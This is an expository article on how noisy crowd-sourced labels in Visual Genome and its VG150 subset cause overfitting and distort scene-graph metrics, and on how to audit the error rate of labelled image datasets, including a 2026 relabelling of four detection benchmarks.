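# Overfitting to noisy human labels in Visual Genome and other large image datasets

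## What it means to overfit human labels

A machine learning model overfits when it fits its training examples more closely than it fits the wider population they came from. If people labeled those examples, the model can also fit their mistakes, omissions and arbitrary choices of wording. Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which crowd workers named objects and the relationships between them, contains many examples of all three.

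Two Visual Genome photographs each show a man on a bike. One annotator labeled the relationship "on" and another labeled it "riding". Neither word is false, but "riding" is more informative. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *NICEST* that annotators often settle for the more common word. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe the same preference in *Fine-Grained Scene Graph Generation with Data Transfer* and report that it leads to conflicting labels for the same kind of scene.

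Suppose two photographs each show a man on a bike, but one is labeled "on" and the other "riding". Training penalizes a model unless it reproduces both labels, even though nothing about the men or the bikes explains the difference. A large neural network can do this by using unrelated details, such as a brick wall in one photograph and a parked van in the other, to tell them apart. Its training score goes up, but learning which word went with the brick wall doesn't help it label a third photograph of a man on a bike.

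A label here is anything an annotator recorded about an image: an object name, a box, an outline, a relationship or a description. Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the ones careful annotators would agree on, including missing labels. Research papers usually call the recorded labels "ground truth", even though they may be wrong.

### Training, validation and test sets

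Anyone training such a model first divides the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. The model adjusts its parameters on the training set alone. The other two are called "held-out" sets because they are kept out of training. Practitioners use the validation set to compare models and choose settings, such as how long to train. Ideally, they use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen model will do on new images. They need a separate test set because choosing a model is also a kind of fitting. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that the winner among many variants often won partly by chance and tends to do worse on later data. In practice, researchers reuse public test sets for years, so these sets often end up serving partly as validation sets.

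The generalization gap is the model's score on its training set minus its score on held-out images. A model that gets 82% of training labels right and 64% of held-out labels right has a gap of 18 points.

The gap between training and validation scores measures how much of the training score fails to carry over to other images, but a large gap is not bad in itself. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, notes that the best predictive models often do far better on training data than on held-out data. If model A scores 70 in training and 60 in validation, and model B scores 95 and 63, B is the better choice even though its gap is three times as wide. The University of Edinburgh notes call it misguided to reject B because of its gap.

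A model can overfit because it has too few examples or because some of its labels are wrong. If a model is trained on twelve correctly labelled photographs of elephants, all taken on dry grass, it may learn to identify elephants by the dry grass. Adding photographs of elephants in rivers and zoos would fix this. To see the effect of wrong labels, suppose annotators labelled 5% of the dogs in a dataset as wolves and made no other mistakes on those images. The noise rate, written ε, is the share of labels that are wrong, so here ε is 0.05. A model that identified every one of these dogs correctly would agree with only 95% of the labels. A model that scores above 95% on these images in training must therefore be reproducing some of the annotators' errors.

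Having the same annotators label more images does not lower ε. It can still help if the errors are scattered, because there are more correct labels to offset each wrong one. If the annotators keep making the same error, the extra labels reinforce it.

### Random errors and shared habits

A random label error can't be predicted from the image, so learning it on one image does not help on another. A shared labelling habit is an error or preference that recurs across images, such as writing "on" where "riding" would fit better, so it appears in both training and held-out images. Li and colleagues describe a case close to pure randomness, in which Visual Genome annotators labelled the relation between a man and his shirt "has" or "with" in no apparent pattern, even within a single image.

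Real labels mix the two. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 training photographs and 1,000 validation photographs all show men riding bikes. In each set, the annotators wrote "on" for 700 and "riding" for 300, and nothing in the pictures predicts which label a photograph got. Careful annotators would have written "riding" every time. The table gives the accuracy of three possible models.

| Model | Training labels | Validation labels | Careful labels on the validation images |
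|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the word for each training image, answers "on" for any other | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Always answers "on" | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Always answers "riding" | 30% | 30% | 100% |

The first model has a gap of 30 points, which comes entirely from the unpredictable part of the labelling. Someone who looks at held-out images will notice it. The second model has no gap, but it is wrong about every photograph by the careful standard. The validation labels contain the same error, so its wrong answers match them. A user would want the third model, but it scores lowest on validation.

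So a held-out set exposes random label errors but can hide habits that annotators share. Reidsma and Carletta made this argument for hand-labelled language data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Random disagreement among annotators contains no pattern, so a learning algorithm can ignore it given enough data. If the disagreement does have a pattern, the algorithm learns it just as it learns real patterns, and its performance then looks better than it is. The argument does not depend on the data being text.

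Random errors also distort held-out scores, but in the opposite direction, so a validation score can understate a model's accuracy. If 5% of the validation labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores about 95%, because its correct answers don't match the wrong labels.

The source of a label error does not settle whether a model can predict it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as measurement and writes the error in a label as β + ρ + σ, where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is whatever varies from one session to the next, such as tiredness. Errors from σ are random almost by definition, but errors from β and ρ can be either predictable or random. A blurred photograph of a coyote may lead nearly everyone to write "dog", which a model can learn from blurred coyotes, or it may lead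 people to make scattered guesses. One annotator's quirk looks like noise if that person labelled forty images out of a hundred thousand, but like a fact about horses if the person labelled every horse.

Sources therefore sometimes classify the same cause differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguity among the causes of random error, while Chew and colleagues count it as systematic. For overfitting, the useful test is whether the error on one image helps predict the label on another.

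### How the scores work

Accuracy, the share of labels a model gets right, is enough when the model predicts a single label. Most work on Visual Genome needs a more elaborate metric because the model predicts a scene graph, which describes an image as objects joined by relationships, such as (man, riding, bike) or (bike, on, road). The middle term is the predicate. Most papers use VG150, a version of the dataset that keeps the 150 most frequent object names and the 50 most frequent predicates.

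A model has to locate the man and the bike as well as name them, so we need a rule for when two boxes count as the same. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two boxes or outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. If two 10-by-10 boxes are offset sideways by 2 units, they overlap by 80 square units and cover 120 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 5 units, the IoU is 0.33. The usual threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to an offset of a third of the box's width.

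Average precision (AP) is the standard score for detecting or outlining objects. The detector returns boxes, each with a confidence, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box of the same class passes the threshold. Evaluators add the boxes one at a time, starting with the most confident, and plot precision (the share of returned boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes AP as the area under that curve, and the overall score is the average over object classes. Suppose annotators labelled two dogs and the detector returns three dog boxes, which are right, wrong and right in order of confidence. Precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is about 0.83, or 83 on the 0 to 100 scale that evaluation software such as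 Detectron2 uses. Many papers report a stricter version, which *DART* (2024) defines as the average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Under that version, a sloppily drawn reference box lowers a model's score even when the model's own box is better.

If the box counted as wrong in that example contained a third dog that the annotators had missed, the detector made no mistake, and its AP would have been 100 with complete labels.

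Missing labels are a much more serious problem for relationships than for objects, because nobody can write down every true relationship in a photograph. *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an average of about 21 objects and 19 relationships per image. Twenty-one objects make 420 ordered pairs, so at least 95% of the pairs in such an image have no recorded relationship, though some of them certainly have a true one. *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (Lu, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts "person taller than person". The prediction may be correct, but AP would still count it as an error if no annotator had recorded it.

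They used recall instead. Recall@K is the share of an image's annotated relationships that appear among the model's K most confident predictions, averaged over images. K is usually 20, 50 or 100. If annotators recorded four relationships and three of them appear among the model's top 50, Recall@50 for that image is 0.75. The other 47 predictions do not affect the score, whether they are false or merely unrecorded. Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics* that recall needs only positive labels, and that scene graph datasets have no labels marking a relationship as absent.

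Omissions still matter, however, because true but unrecorded relationships take up places in the top K. Matching against the recorded labels is also strict. Under the standard protocol, which *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows, a prediction counts only if both boxes reach an IoU of 0.5 and all three words match. "Man on bike" gets no credit where the annotator wrote "man riding bike", nor does "with" where the annotator wrote "has".

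Recall@K also favours common predicates. Suppose the held-out images contain 90 relationships labelled "on" and 10 labelled "riding", and a model finds 81 of the first and none of the second. Its overall recall is 81%. Mean Recall@K averages the recall of each predicate, which gives (0.9 + 0) / 2, or 0.45. The gap can be larger on real data. *Haystack* (2023) reports that on PSG, a related scene graph dataset with 56 predicates, a model that got only "on", "beside" and "over" right would reach a Recall@K of 0.42. Its mean Recall@K would be 3/56, about 0.05.

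Papers compute mean recall in different ways, so their published figures may not be comparable. The 2024 review defines it image by image, over the predicates present in each image, whereas *DSFlash* (Lorenz, Kovganko and colleagues, 2026) pools all images for each predicate before averaging.

### The question in practice

Training a larger model on VG150, or training the same model for longer, might raise Recall@50 from 0.60 to 0.75 on the training images but only from 0.58 to 0.61 on the validation images. In that case, 12 of the 15 points gained on the training images do not carry over to the validation images.

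The four numbers above are consistent with three explanations. The labels may be noisy, and the model has learned which photograph got "on" and which got "riding". The model may instead have more capacity than the number of images can support, in which case it would show a gap even if every label were right. The split may also be the cause. Held-out results predict performance on new images only if both sets come from the same source in the same way, and validation images taken from another collection, or labelled under other instructions, can lower the score whatever the model has learned. Each explanation calls for different work (relabelling, a more constrained model or more images, a new split), some of it expensive.

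## How Visual Genome was labelled and where its labels go wrong

Noisy labels are a plausible cause of such a gap on VG150 because of how people produced them. *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced Visual Genome and describes the labelling process. The dataset consists of the photographs that appear in both COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday scenes, and YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr uploads. The first version of the paper gives a total of 108,249 images, but the Visual Genome project page and later papers give 108,077.

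More than 33,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote and checked the labels over six months. They could use any words they liked, so one worker might write "man" where another would write "person" or "boy".

### The annotation pipeline

Krishna and colleagues first asked workers for relationships directly, but the workers mostly supplied easy ones, such as a man wearing a shirt. When the researchers asked for ordinary descriptions instead, workers started with the most striking part of the picture and then described the rest. The pipeline therefore collects sentences first and turns them into scene graphs afterwards.

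The first worker draws three boxes on an image and describes what each contains. The next worker sees the image with some of the earlier descriptions and adds three more, and this continues until the image has 50 descriptions. The released dataset averages 42 per image, presumably because later checks removed some.

To keep the descriptions varied, software rejects a new one that is too similar to an earlier description of the same image or to any of the 100 most common descriptions in the dataset. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the words and short word sequences that two phrases share, and the cut-off is 0.7. Because BLEU compares only wording, the software can accept two phrases that mean the same thing. For example, "man on a bike" and "man riding a bike" share three of their four words and one of their three word pairs, so their BLEU score over words and pairs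 is √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.5. A worker whose first phrase is rejected also has a reason to reword the same fact or leave it out. The list of common descriptions is meant to stop phrases like "sky is blue" from filling the dataset, but it also leaves many blue skies unrecorded.

One worker then reads each description, picks out the objects and draws a box around each. The box must contain the whole object and fit it to within four pixels. Krishna and colleagues wanted one pixel but judged that most workers could not manage it. The four-pixel tolerance matters more for small objects. If an object is exactly 20 pixels square, a box 24 pixels square also passes, and the IoU of the two is 400/576, or 0.69. For an object 10 pixels square, the IoU with a box 14 pixels square is 0.51, barely above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match.

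The worker also sees a list of objects that others have already boxed in the same image, so someone who reads "person" can pick the existing box marked "man". If the worker misses the match, the same object gets a second box with a different name. Reusing the existing box keeps the first worker's name for the object, even if it wasn't the best one.

Next, workers extract attributes and relationships from each description. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", they record that the woman is in the shorts and behind the man, with "standing" as an attribute of the woman. Another worker could reasonably record "standing behind" as a single relationship, and the dataset contains compound predicates such as "standing on" alongside plain "on". Relationships that nobody described are missing, however obvious they are in the picture.

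Each description now has its own small graph, and the pipeline merges these into one scene graph per image. Workers decide whether two boxes show the same object only if the boxes have an IoU of at least 0.8 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.9). The two acceptable boxes around the 20-pixel object overlap less than that, so no worker compares them. The object therefore stays in the graph twice, with its relationships divided between the copies.

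Duplicates and poor boxes are common in Visual Genome. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) cleaned the object labels by hand for *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing*. On average, they corrected 22 boxes or names per image, deleted 7.4 boxes and merged 5.4 duplicates, which reduced the number of objects per image from 38 to about 25.

Workers also check every label. For everything except objects, three workers vote on whether the label is factually correct, and it stays if at least two say it is. Voting catches most isolated mistakes. If each voter independently misses a false label 10% of the time, the label survives with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³, or 2.8%. Voting is much less effective if all three workers misread the picture in the same way. For objects, workers instead make "rapid judgments" using an interface that shows them items in quick succession and is about ten times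 as fast as voting.

Voters check whether each label is true, but nobody checks whether similar scenes get the same label or whether any labels are missing. Three voters would approve "man on bike" in one photograph, and three others would approve "man riding bike" in a similar one.

Only the last step deals with inconsistent wording. Krishna and colleagues mapped the workers' words to WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Software chose the most common sense of each word, with hand-written rules for frequent mistakes such as reading "table" as a table of data. Workers then confirmed the choice or picked a better one. On hand-checked samples, the mapping was right for 86% of noun phrases but only 77.6% of relationships.

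The mapping also leaves out prepositions, because WordNet does not contain them. It therefore does not cover "on", the most common relationship in the dataset, and cannot merge "with" and "has". The Visual Genome readme for version 1.4, dated July 2017, lists cleaner object labels and two files of synonyms, one for objects and one for relationships, which users have to apply themselves.

### How VG150 was cut from the free vocabulary

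Annotators wrote labels in their own words, which produced a vocabulary too large to train on. *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (Neau, Santos and colleagues, 2023) counts about 53,000 object names and 27,000 predicates, more than half of which occur only once. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (2020) reports 75,000 object names and 37,000 predicates, and 92% of those predicates have at most ten examples. The counts differ because they depend on how much the text is cleaned first.

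Xu and colleagues drew up the lists of 150 object names and 50 predicates that define VG150. VG150 includes a relationship only if its predicate and both of its objects are on the lists. If "spatula" is not among the 150 names, then (woman, holding, spatula) is excluded even though "holding" is among the 50 predicates.

According to Neau and colleagues, the cut reduces the average number of relationships per image from 19.02 to 6.98 and leaves more than 28% of images with only one. In *The Topology and Language of Relationships in the Visual Genome Dataset*, Abou Chacra and Zelek, who call the cut VG200, count 622,705 remaining relationships out of about 2 million. That is 5.8 per image across all 108,077 images, so the average of 6.98 probably excludes images that lost all their relationships.

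When Recall@K is averaged over images, an image with one recorded relationship counts as much as an image with fifteen, but its score can only be 0 or 1. If the annotator wrote "on" and the model predicts "riding", the image scores 0. A sizeable part of any validation score on VG150 therefore depends on which word one annotator chose for an image's only recorded relationship.

Selecting predicates by frequency also does not merge synonyms. The 50 predicates include "laying on" and "lying on" as separate classes, as Abou Chacra and Zelek point out, so a model that learns to tell them apart has learned which spelling an annotator preferred.

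Xu and colleagues put 70% of the images in the training set and 30% in the test set, with no validation set. *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation* (2018) gives the sizes as 75,651 and 32,422. Later papers, including *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, usually take 5,000 of the training images for validation. Neau and colleagues count only images that still have VG150 labels, which gives 68,538 for training, 5,000 for validation and 31,876 for testing. Some papers use other splits of Visual Genome, so it helps to check which split a published score is based on. The validation and test images went through the same pipeline and the same cut as the training images, and their labels reflect the same labelling habits.

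### Three kinds of predicate error

Li and colleagues sort the faulty predicate labels into three kinds: a vague word where a precise one would fit, a random choice between synonyms, and a relationship that nobody labelled.

The relationship counts reflect the preference for vague words. Abou Chacra and Zelek count 622,705 relationships in VG150, of which 196,495 (32%) are "on" and 6,335 are "riding". Some of the "on" relationships had no better word, but "on" covers very different arrangements. The subject's box lies inside the object's box in 53% of them, as with fruit on a tree, and the boxes partly overlap in another 23%, as with a person on a sidewalk. "In" also covers varied arrangements. The subject's box lies inside the object's in only 35% of cases, and the object's box lies inside the subject's in 15%, as when a hand holds a bottle larger than itself.

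Random choice between synonyms widens the generalization gap, but the preference for vague words doesn't necessarily, because most annotators share it. Li and colleagues plotted thousands of man-and-shirt pairs labelled "has" or "with" by their visual features. The two labels were mixed together with no visible boundary, so a model can reproduce the labels only by memorizing individual pairs.

Annotators can also use the same word in different senses. *COPA-SG* (Lorenz, Phatak et al., 2025) gives the example of a chair "behind" a table. Some people use the word whenever the chair is farther away, while others use it only if the table partly hides the chair. If the dataset doesn't record who labelled which image, a model can't infer which meaning applies.

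Missing relationships are by far the most common label error. Xu and colleagues found that only 1.6% of possible object pairs in their cleaned version of the dataset had a labelled relationship, and Lorenz and colleagues put the figure for Visual Genome at 3.4%. Many of the remaining pairs, such as a shoe and a distant cloud, have no relationship worth naming, but others clearly do. Li and colleagues show an image with lettering painted on a window where no annotator had linked the two.

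Training usually treats an unlabelled pair of objects as an example of "no relationship", so these omissions become wrong labels. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers et al., 2017), whose model is still a standard point of comparison, used three unlabelled pairs for every labelled one in training. If one in five of those unlabelled pairs does have a relationship, then for every 10 labelled pairs the model trains on 30 unlabelled ones, 6 of them wrongly marked "no relationship". That makes 15% of its predicate labels false, even if every labelled pair has the right predicate.

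Even pairs that have a label are usually missing others that also apply. Only 5% of the linked pairs that Zellers and colleagues trained on have more than one predicate, although a man riding a bike is also on it. Training therefore penalizes a model for predicting a second correct predicate. Li and colleagues designed NICE to correct all three kinds of error automatically.

### Missing inverses and surplus parts

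Some omissions follow a pattern, most clearly those of inverse relationships. For example, if a lamp is above a table, the table is under the lamp. Abou Chacra and Zelek counted how often Visual Genome records both directions for the same two boxes.

| Recorded relationship | Inverse | Share of cases where the inverse is also recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | B under A | 2% |
| A under B | B above A | 4% |
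| A behind B | B in front of A | 2% |
| A in front of B | B behind A | 5% |
| A near B | B near A | 6% |

The last row is a rare direct measurement of missing labels. If A is near B, then B is near A, but about 94% of the "near" relationships in VG150 have no label for the reverse relationship.

Abou Chacra and Zelek trace the pattern to how people talk about space. Speakers tend to describe a smaller or more interesting thing by its position relative to a larger or more stable one, and they leave the reverse unsaid because listeners can infer it. Of the roughly 243,000 VG150 relationships that involve people, a person is the subject in about 84% and the object in only 19%. A model lacks the background knowledge to infer the reverse. In its training data, "man on bike" is a relationship and "bike under man" is an unlabelled pair. Learning that rule can raise its score on held-out images,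 because annotators left out the same kinds of relationships there.

Annotators can also label the same relationship in either direction, using a different predicate for each. Zellers and colleagues observe that "wheel on bike" and "bike has wheel" are interchangeable, and that the predicate depends on whether the annotator started from the part or the whole. Abou Chacra and Zelek found that only 5% of "has" relationships are also recorded in reverse as "on". A model that finds the wheel and the bike but picks the phrasing the annotator didn't use therefore usually gets no credit.

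Part-whole relationships such as "man has head" are common in Visual Genome, even though Krishna and colleagues collected descriptions partly to avoid the obvious. They make up 55.1% of the occurrences among the 25 most frequent relationships in VG150. To estimate their share of the whole dataset, Neau and colleagues compared each relationship with the part-whole entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Their filter flagged 416,318 relationships, or 18% of all annotations before the VG150 cut. On 1,000 relationships they had sorted by hand, 83% of those the filter flagged were part-whole, and it caught 64% of the true cases. Correcting for both figures would put the real share nearer 23%.

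Imprecise labels can't be identified from the predicate alone. Visual Genome uses "has" both for parts, as in "man has nose", and for actions, as in "man has surfboard", where "carrying" would be the better word.

Part-whole labels such as "man has nose" are mostly true, but they are poor training data because someone who had never seen the photograph could guess them. A later section covers how well a model can do on the test set by such guessing. These labels also make the problem of missing labels worse. Only some pairs of a man and his visible nose are labelled, usually for no reason that can be seen in the picture, and the rest go into training as pairs with no relationship. Neau and colleagues found that part-whole relationships were heavily over-represented in the test-set output of one debiased version of the Neural Motifs model. The most over-represented one appeared 14.5 times as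 often as in the labels.

### Visual Genome in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have known about most of these faults for years and still use the dataset. Neau and Falomir (2026), in *REACT++*, call it the most widely used dataset for scene graph generation, but for their main tests they prefer two cleaner alternatives, PSG and a set of indoor scenes called IndoorVG. Their results suggest that label quality affects how much a better object detector helps. On PSG, replacing an older detector with a newer one raised AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from about 35 to 53. On VG150, the newer detector reached 31.8, against 29.2 for a published system built on the older one. Neau and Falomir suspect that poor boxes and ambiguous classes such as "men" and "people" confused the newer detector. The VG150 comparison uses other groups' reported scores, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

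Others use the scene graphs as raw material for testing models that combine images and text, and they clean them heavily first. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) list their steps in *Where Does Composition Break?*:

- They drop object names, attributes and predicates that occur fewer than 20 times, along with vague objects ("front", "side"), body parts such as "leg" and "arm", and the predicates "has" and "with".
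- They correct spelling, merge synonymous object names through WordNet, and separate attributes that workers wrote into a name, as in "black coat".
- They discard boxes under 20 pixels in either dimension and merge duplicates from an IoU of 0.5 upward, a much looser test than the 0.8 of the original pipeline.
- They leave out objects that a caption could not single out, such as one of two doors in the same image.

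Dropping "has" and "with" removes the random choice between them, but it also discards every relationship that used either word. The remaining relationships yielded captions for about 4,000 images. For a sample of the test questions, three people then chose between the true caption and an altered one, and picked the true one about 94% of the time. That is a good result for labels from this source, but it applies only to the small part of the dataset that was kept.

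*PolarFlow* (2026), which trains a model to generate graphs without using images, filters the data even more heavily. It keeps only the 20 most frequent objects, relationships and attributes, and only scenes with 20 to 40 nodes and at least 25 links. The 119 graphs that contain a loop make up about 37.5% of those left, which implies that roughly 320 graphs remain from a dataset of 108,077 images.

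Other datasets also reuse Visual Genome's labels, and their users may not recognise them. GQA, a large set of questions about images, takes its scene graphs from Visual Genome, and *FG-GraphBench* (2026) builds more detailed graphs on top of GQA's. *FG-GraphBench* also attaches GQA's graphs to the photographs that GQA shares with COCO, so someone who evaluates a model on those images may be using relationships that Visual Genome's workers wrote a decade earlier.

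## How to measure the error rate of a labelled image set

To find the noise rate ε of a dataset, someone has to label part of it again, more carefully, and count how often the new labels contradict the old ones. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that only 18% of publications on human-labelled datasets gave an error rate, and that the median sample used to estimate those rates was 200 items.

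### Drawing the sample and writing the rules

The sample has to be random. Auditors who check only the images a model got wrong will find more errors per hour, but the error rate in those images doesn't apply to the rest of the set. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend random sampling for this reason. They also advise drawing whole images rather than single boxes. Boxes in one image usually share an annotator, a scene and a degree of blur, so their errors tend to be correlated. If each image has 20 boxes and errors in the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so 400 boxes from 20 images carry about as much information as 138 boxes from 138 images.

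The auditors then write labelling rules, which determine much of the result. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the relabelling of the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Annotators first labelled every object they could find. Some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context, so an image's labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The final rule covers only objects that stand out at first sight. An audit of Visual Genome would need a rule on whether "on" is an error where "riding" fits. Counting it as an error would give a far higher noise rate, so the auditors would do well to report the rate both ways.

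Written definitions also make annotators more consistent. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, Diao and Giunchiglia (2026) gave some crowd workers only class names and others a hierarchy of visual descriptions, such as "crimson face and yellow-and-black wings" for a goldfinch. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.912 with names and 0.974 with descriptions. A task of 50 images took 4.1 minutes with names and 5.5 minutes with descriptions.

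### Relabelling and settling disputes

Several people then label each sampled image without seeing the original label or each other's answers. A discussion or an extra annotator can settle disagreements caused by mistakes. Other disagreements have no right answer, and the auditors should count those separately.

The measured error rate depends on how ambiguous labels are counted. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked a test that asks models whether a given object appears in a photograph. Two people agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. They judged 9.3% of the recorded "yes" answers wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. The error rate for these "yes" answers is therefore 9.3% if ambiguous labels count as acceptable, 10.8% if they are excluded, and 23.1% if they count as errors.

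### Reporting the rate with an interval

Suppose auditors draw 400 images at random from a set of 100,000 with one label each, and find 60 wrong labels. The estimate is 60/400, or 15%, but another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such samples. For an observed share p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

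(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here the centre is 0.153 and the half-width is 0.035, so the interval runs from about 11.8% to 18.8%. Halving the width takes a sample about four times as large. With the same share of errors, a sample of 200 gives 10.7% to 20.6% and a sample of 1,600 gives 13.3% to 16.8%.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable at low error rates. For 2 errors in 100, it gives an interval of −0.7% to 4.7%, whereas the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%. Klie and colleagues advise against the textbook formula and prefer an exact interval that allows for sampling without replacement, which matters when auditors check a large part of a small batch.

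Sometimes auditors only need to know whether a batch of labels is good enough to use. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling for this, a method from factory inspection in which auditors reject a batch if a sample from it contains more than a set number of errors. In the simplest plan, they check 59 labels and accept the batch only if all are right. A large batch with 5% errors passes less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). But a batch with only 1% errors fails 45% of the time, so practical plans check more labels and allow a few errors. Klie and colleagues found that such plans need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

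### Why agreement is not correctness

The interval reflects only sampling error, not mistakes by the auditors. High agreement doesn't rule out such mistakes. Volkov and colleagues describe a snake that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper. It was a sidewinder, an unrelated species that looks almost identical to non-experts, so any number of annotators might have agreed on the wrong name. The researchers confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

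In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller asked five crowd workers to review each suspect label. In a few cases, all five approved a wrong correction. Shared labelling habits, such as writing "on" for "riding", cause the same kind of unanimous error on a larger scale.

Auditors' own mistakes matter most when a dataset is fairly clean. If 1% of the original labels are wrong and the auditors misjudge 3% of the images, they will report an error rate of about 4%, mostly because of their own mistakes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit when they audited four object detection datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Experts estimated that 1.4% to 3.9% of objects had the wrong class in the original labels, depending on the dataset, and 3.0% to 4.4% in the new reference labels. The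 differences were not statistically significant, so the extra care taken with the new labels had not measurably improved the class names.

### Why a proposed label biases annotators

A cheaper audit shows people the original label and asks whether it is right, as Visual Genome's own voting step did. People tend to accept the label they are shown. If 15% of labels are wrong, and reviewers approve all the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, the measured error rate will be 10.5%.

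Penquitt and colleagues measured this bias. In their main procedure, annotators saw a proposed class for each box and could confirm it or pick another. They then had 11 people label a random sample of the same objects with no proposal. Showing a proposal raised that class's share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects, 7.0 for Pascal VOC and 6.1 for Cityscapes, but made almost no difference on KITTI. The bias is largest where classes are easy to confuse, which is where independent answers matter most to an audit. Labelling without a proposal took about twice as long.

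A statistical correction can remove part of the bias. Penquitt and colleagues adapted one from *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023). Its simplified form assumes that a share δ of annotators accept any plausible proposal and the rest judge for themselves. If a share A of all annotators accept a proposed class, the share who would choose it unprompted is about (A − δ)/(1 − δ). With A at 0.8 and δ at 0.4, that is 0.67. The correction cut the excess for kitchen objects from 16.8 to 7.2 points.

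The design of the checking task also affects how many errors people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure for each suggestion they rejected. Bonus payments made no consistent difference. The task involved no photographs, but the finding probably applies to image labels too, so an audit form should make it as easy to reject a label as to accept it.

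Beck and colleagues also point out that agreement between annotators can overstate label quality when they all saw the same suggestion. They add that errors in such workflows tend to be more systematic than errors people make unaided, so held-out images are less likely to expose them.

Suggestions help people notice objects they would otherwise miss, so careful projects still use them. Volkov and colleagues showed annotators a model's 20 most likely classes for each image. In a partial version of the same project, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. They saw the competing labels without knowing their source. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

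### The 2026 audit of four detection datasets

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled images from COCO, Pascal VOC (everyday photographs in 20 classes), Cityscapes and KITTI (both street scenes). Three annotators marked every possible object of a given class with a point, each adding any that earlier annotators had missed. Two more drew or corrected a box around each point. At least 11 people then chose a class for each box, and the researchers counted an object if more than half of the votes went to one class. The work took 5,000 paid hours at €4.50 an hour, and the budget did not cover relabelling COCO's training set of about 118,000 images.

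The table compares the new reference labels with the original ones. The last three columns give errors as a percentage of the original number of objects. A missing object has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box, and a misaligned box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an original box.

| Dataset | Original objects | Reference objects | Change | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
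| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

Missing objects are the most common error in every dataset, and wrong classes are rare. In COCO, the number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218.

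Part of this comes from a difference in labelling rules. COCO's annotators could cover a dense group with a single "crowd" label, and KITTI has "don't care" regions where nobody labelled anything. Most of the missing objects are also small. If we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and have at least 80% of the votes, COCO's missing objects fall from 44.1% to 7.3%, and misaligned boxes become the larger problem at 9.5%.

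Experts who separately checked 600 COCO images gave a lower estimate, that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects, plus or minus 1 point. They counted about 7.8 objects per image, against 10.3 in the reference labels, so they probably counted more strictly. The margin is too narrow, because it is what 4,666 independent objects would give, and missed objects cluster in crowded images. The reference labels missed 6.1%.

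They had other gaps too. Of the 3,057 original COCO boxes with no counterpart in the new labels, reviewers accepted two thirds as real objects. (LVIS, another dataset that labels COCO photographs, allows a second check, which a later section covers.)

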